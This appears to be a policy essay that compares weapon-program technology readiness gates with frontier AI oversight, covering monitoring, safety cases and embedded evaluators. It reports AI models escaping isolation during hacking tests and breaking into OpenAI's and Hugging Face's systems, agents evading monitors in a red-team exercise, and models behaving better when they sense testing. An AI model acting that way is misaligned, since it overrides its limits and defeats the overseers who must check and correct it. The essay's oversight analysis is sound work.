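FCS engineers worked toward written requirements and mostly fell short, whereas AI developers often discover an ability by testing a model they already have. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI needed stronger safeguards because of these abilities.

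Even the word "threshold" differs. In a weapon requirement it is the least performance the buyer will accept, while in an AI company's safety policy it is usually a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted such thresholds in nine company policies for its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

This weakens the case for copying GAO's TRL 7 rule, because a rule that makes programs wait until their technology works will seldom delay a technology that keeps working sooner than people expected.

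The difference shrinks when a government needs reliability. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99 percent of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes along the way. It will finish the job correctly only about 37 percent of the time, although a demonstration of any single step would look excellent. Some abilities also are not ready on time, as Replicator's managers found with the software for mixed swarms of drones.

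### Who pays, and what a developer can undo

Taxpayers lost most of the $14 billion that the Army spent on FCS. If an AI company trains a disappointing model, its investors bear the loss and a government can buy from a competitor. GAO designed its knowledge points to protect public money, so they matter less where the money is private.

But investors do not bear all of the harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that when the company tested its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Under a government-led project, the public would pay for development as well as bear harm from accidents, and this difference from FCS would disappear.

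Developers can also revise software every week, while the Army would have needed years to redesign a vehicle that was eight tons too heavy. They can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did within a day in June 2026. This advantage probably justifies a lighter process for a model that only drafts text.

Being able to revise a model helps less when the model acts by itself, because a revision doesn't reverse what it has already done. A developer also cannot recall a model after other people have copied its files. Frequent revision also makes test results go out of date sooner. GAO's ratings from January 2009 still described the FCS designs in March, but a safety test of an AI model may describe a version that users stopped running weeks ago. That is more a reason to make the gates quick and repeat them often than to drop them.

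### No single place to test it

The higher TRLs require a test in the right environment. That environment was easy to choose for the bicycle lamp, but a general-purpose model has no single one. The same model may summarize memos in one office, write software in another and help pick targets in a third, so a rating based on memos is no evidence of how well it helps pick targets.

Rating each use separately mostly works, but it means rating more than the model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, including whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. A government would therefore need to rate the model together with its tools, its permissions and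 the people watching it. Two ministries could use the same model and deserve different ratings.

### A readiness scale for machine learning

Researchers have already adapted the TRL scale to this kind of software. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, proposed ten levels:

| Level | Stage | What it would mean for software that finds tumors in scans |
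|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | A researcher has an idea for a better method |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Early experiments on small samples of data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | The method works on a test problem that resembles the real one |
| 3 | System development | Engineers rewrite the research code so that others can rely on it |
| 4 | Proof of concept | The software works on real scans for a real medical purpose |
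| 5 | Machine learning "capability" | The method is ready to pass from the research team to a product team |
| 6 | Application development | The team builds it into a usable product |
| 7 | Integration | It works with a hospital's image archive and records |
| 8 | Mission-ready | Final trials lead to a decision on whether to deploy |
| 9 | Deployment | Staff watch for declining accuracy, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner |

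The tumor example is invented. At each level, reviewers decide whether the project may move up, and the team records its evidence, assumptions and known weaknesses on a "TRL card" that stays with the project. Teams can also return a project to an earlier level. If the software fails on scans from a new machine at level 7, they may go back to level 4 and collect more data.

The scale fixes two problems FCS had. RAND had complained that ordinary TRLs describe each technology on its own, and Lavin and colleagues gave integration its own level. They also treated a return to an earlier level as a normal part of the work, whereas a bad rating in FCS had no automatic consequence.

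The scale fits frontier models less well, partly because it assumes a team with a defined problem to solve. A company trains a frontier model first and learns many of its uses later. This mismatch is manageable because an agency could still apply the scale to each use, starting at about level 4.

The order of the levels is a more serious problem. Reviews at every level consider risks, but the scale tracks a product's progress toward its users, as though the main danger began once it reached them. Apollo Research pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the harm did not depend on customers using them.

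The scale also uses a single set of levels for everything. A model that does its job very well but that nobody can reliably monitor might score well on most of the evidence, so an agency would need to assess its means of control separately.

### When safety is the part that isn't ready

The differences described so far mostly concern capability. A narrower version of the FCS argument could still apply, in which the immature technology is the means of testing, monitoring and containing a model. Here, "safety readiness" means the maturity of those methods.

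The best current evidence concerns monitoring. A model is monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports from that work that many of the properties that allow oversight are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

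Developers have reached similar conclusions. One common way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded from imperfect measures that future, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

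Some safeguards are improving. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, said that the institute's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours with a later generation, about 40 times as long. The testers could still get around the protections of every system they tried. This evidence concerns users who try to misuse a model, while the weakening concerns people's ability to see what the model itself is doing. The first can improve while the second declines, just as FCS armor and mine protection advanced in 2008 while the network stayed at TRL 5.

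Safety readiness can also fall while the safeguards stay the same. FCS ratings dropped when reviewers looked more closely or the Army changed a design, but a monitor can lose its rating because the model it watches has improved. Any rating therefore has to include the model version it applies to.

This narrower argument holds up fairly well against the objections. When abilities arrive early, there is less time to build safeguards, which makes the argument stronger. Private funding does not protect outsiders from accidents, and weekly revisions make it harder to keep monitoring up to date. The problem of the missing environment remains, but an agency can handle it by rating each use.

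Christoph Winter makes the related legal argument that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability (*Suspicious Minds*, Winter 2026). For a government this is also a practical problem, because an official cannot answer to a legislature for decisions she had no means of checking.

### An invented example: a ministry's agent

Suppose a housing ministry wants an AI agent to handle applications for help with rent. The agent would read the documents, check them against other records, write the decision and pay the money. The ministry rates four things separately on a 1-to-9 scale modeled on TRLs.

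| What the ministry rates | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent worked alongside staff for three months and agreed with experienced officials in 96 percent of cases | 7 |
| Testing | Testers tried ordinary cases and known frauds in a copy of the real system, but few new tricks | 6 |
| Monitoring | In a laboratory, monitoring software caught 120 of 200 improper payments that testers had planted | 4 |
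| Containment | The agent cannot reach other systems, large payments need an official's signature, and staff have shut it down in drills | 7 |

The ministry has also decided in advance what each rating allows:

- **1 to 3:** the agent may use only made-up data
- **4 or 5:** the agent drafts decisions, and an official makes every one
- **6:** the agent may run a small pilot with capped payments
- **7 or above:** the agent may work routinely

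The ratings average 6, which would permit a pilot, but the lowest is 4, so under a rule that follows the lowest rating the agent may only write drafts. The rule makes sense because of the wrong payments a monitor would miss. If the agent handled 50,000 cases a year and paid wrongly in 1 percent of them, it would make 500 wrong payments, and a monitor that misses 40 percent would overlook 200. The agent's accuracy on the other 49,500 cases would not help the ministry find those 200.

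The engineers improve the monitor until it catches 190 of 200 planted payments in the copy of the real system. The monitoring rating rises to 6, and the pilot starts. Then the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, whose decisions match those of officials in 98 percent of cases but which writes down less of its reasoning. The same monitor now catches 130 of 200 planted payments, so the monitoring rating falls back to 4 and the agent returns to drafting, whereas a ministry that looked only at capability would have expanded the pilot.

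GAO used essentially the same rule for weapon programs, where one critical technology below TRL 7 was enough to fail the test.

The rule can be too strict because one safeguard sometimes makes up for a weakness in another. An agent that can't make payments needs much less monitoring. The ministry could take away the agent's power to pay and rate the smaller job, which is easier than waiting for a perfect monitor. A harder problem is that someone has to assign the ratings. The FCS program office rated its own technologies and scored several too high, and a ministry with a public launch date might do the same.

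### What the companies have set up

AI companies have begun to set up their own gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use, and release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

| OpenAI's stage | Main safeguard | Nearest step in a weapon program |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated environment | Development, after Milestone B |
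| Use by staff | Test the model's alignment and watch its behavior closely | A limited user test |
| Release | Protect against misuse and misbehavior on a large scale | The production decision |

The company also wants a safety case for its largest training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. This would put a check in the middle of development, a stage at which FCS had no check that could stop the program. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous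 as those in aviation would be hard.

OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, but its own research predicts that one important kind of monitoring will get weaker. If that happens, the company would have to replace that evidence or accept a weaker case.

Outsiders can now check some of this work. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like that of an employee. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. The main terms of the five arrangements, as the assessors and companies have described them, are these:

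| Assessor and company | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's assessments of risk | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | What employees tell the assessors needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publication |
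| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | No published results on models that only OpenAI staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers think the company has fallen short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable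 to an employee's.

The first results suggest that even limited access is valuable. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read the private version. From its figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but easy to misread, much like the Army's TRL 6 rating for armor that it intended to use only in prototypes.

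METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them.

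### Five oversight lessons

**Proof by demonstration** carries over best. GAO wrote in June 2026 that weapon programs still pass early reviews on "paperwork and promises", and a safety case could become more paperwork if its evidence is weak. Demonstrations are much cheaper for AI than for a brigade. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the researchers started work. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

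A demonstration is weaker evidence when it finds no problems. Unlike an FCS radio, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than usual. Cotra also notes that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught a model to do well on tests for good behavior. Testers therefore need to plant problems and see whether the safeguards catch them, as the invented ministry did.

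**Expertise and independence** are hard to combine in frontier AI evaluation, as they were in the FCS review teams. Anthropic lists both as conditions and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the people who know frontier models best tend to work for the developers or hope to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

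Cotra's remedy is to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. GAO did something similar when it published the rating of each FCS technology. Companies will always hold back some commercial secrets, but METR's right to describe the effect of redactions is a reasonable second best.

The need for **in-house engineers** may be the most neglected lesson. The Army had too few engineers to properly check the work on the FCS network. A government that relies on company safety cases, or on assessors whom companies have let in, will have the same problem unless it employs people who can tell a good case from a bad one. The UK institute shows that a government can hire such people, but as of February 2026 the Pentagon had left most posts in its Responsible AI Division empty.

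**Payment for results** is the lesson that transfers least well. The Army paid Boeing a fee for completing reviews rather than for achieving results. Governments fund little frontier AI development, so they have less money to withhold. They could still tie payment to results in contracts for particular uses, for example by paying a supplier more if its monitor catches most of the errors that the ministry plants. But a supplier might train its monitor to pass the test, so the ministry would have to keep its tests secret and change them often.

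The opposite lesson applies to assessors, whose evaluations would be worthless if their pay depended on the verdict. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

**A defined point for stopping** needs some adaptation. Congress gave FCS a go/no-go review tied to a design review. Nobody knows when an AI model will gain a dangerous ability, so an event is a better trigger than a date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI also says it can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, and it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after one gained limited access to the internet.

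The weakness of company safety frameworks is that companies decide for themselves how to apply them. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. GAO's complaint that FCS was judged by its own markers also applies to any company that writes its thresholds, measures itself against them and may revise them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to assess what 12 of these frameworks commit companies to do. It noted that new laws increasingly rely on the frameworks to hold companies to account, so vague wording now has legal consequences.

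Outside findings also need to affect the decision. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if decision-makers give them little weight. The Pentagon gave independent ratings too little weight when it approved FCS. A government could avoid repeating that mistake by stating in its contracts which findings suspend the use of a model.

### Would gates lose the race?

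Gates take time, and a rival may skip them. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Both would run past the Pentagon's 30 days. If China or another competitor had equally good models and skipped such checks, its forces could have a months-long advantage with each new generation. Companies face this pressure too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

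This objection is stronger for AI than it was for FCS, because a year's delay matters far more for a model than for a tank. But skipping the gates did not make FCS fast. The Manhattan Project did save time by skipping them, though it had backup methods and an unusually good reason to hurry. A government that wants to copy it should be able to say what it is racing to achieve and what harm failure would do.

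The gate in the ministry example also delays only one risky use. The agent goes on drafting decisions, and the supplier is free to work on its next model. An unsafe agent may not be much of an advantage either. In the Hugging Face incident, the models also broke into their own developer's research systems, perhaps first, and a military whose agents did that during a crisis would gain very little from having them early.

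The objection is hardest to answer when the gate would delay training the next frontier model, because then a rival really could pull ahead. Cotra thinks companies should slow down on their own where they need to, but that lasting safety will probably require shared standards across the industry and in other countries. OpenAI has similarly called for joint action by companies and government measures to make sure that "safety keeps pace with capabilities".

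That answer would work if the standards existed. Cotra herself says that the field lacks the prerequisites for discussing them, including a shared picture of what each company does now and how well it works. Rivals would also need a way to check each other's compliance, and companies that will not yet let a friendly assessor read their internal messages are far from allowing that. Until then, a government that directs AI can apply gates to its own uses without giving up much, but if it holds back development itself, it risks others not doing the same.
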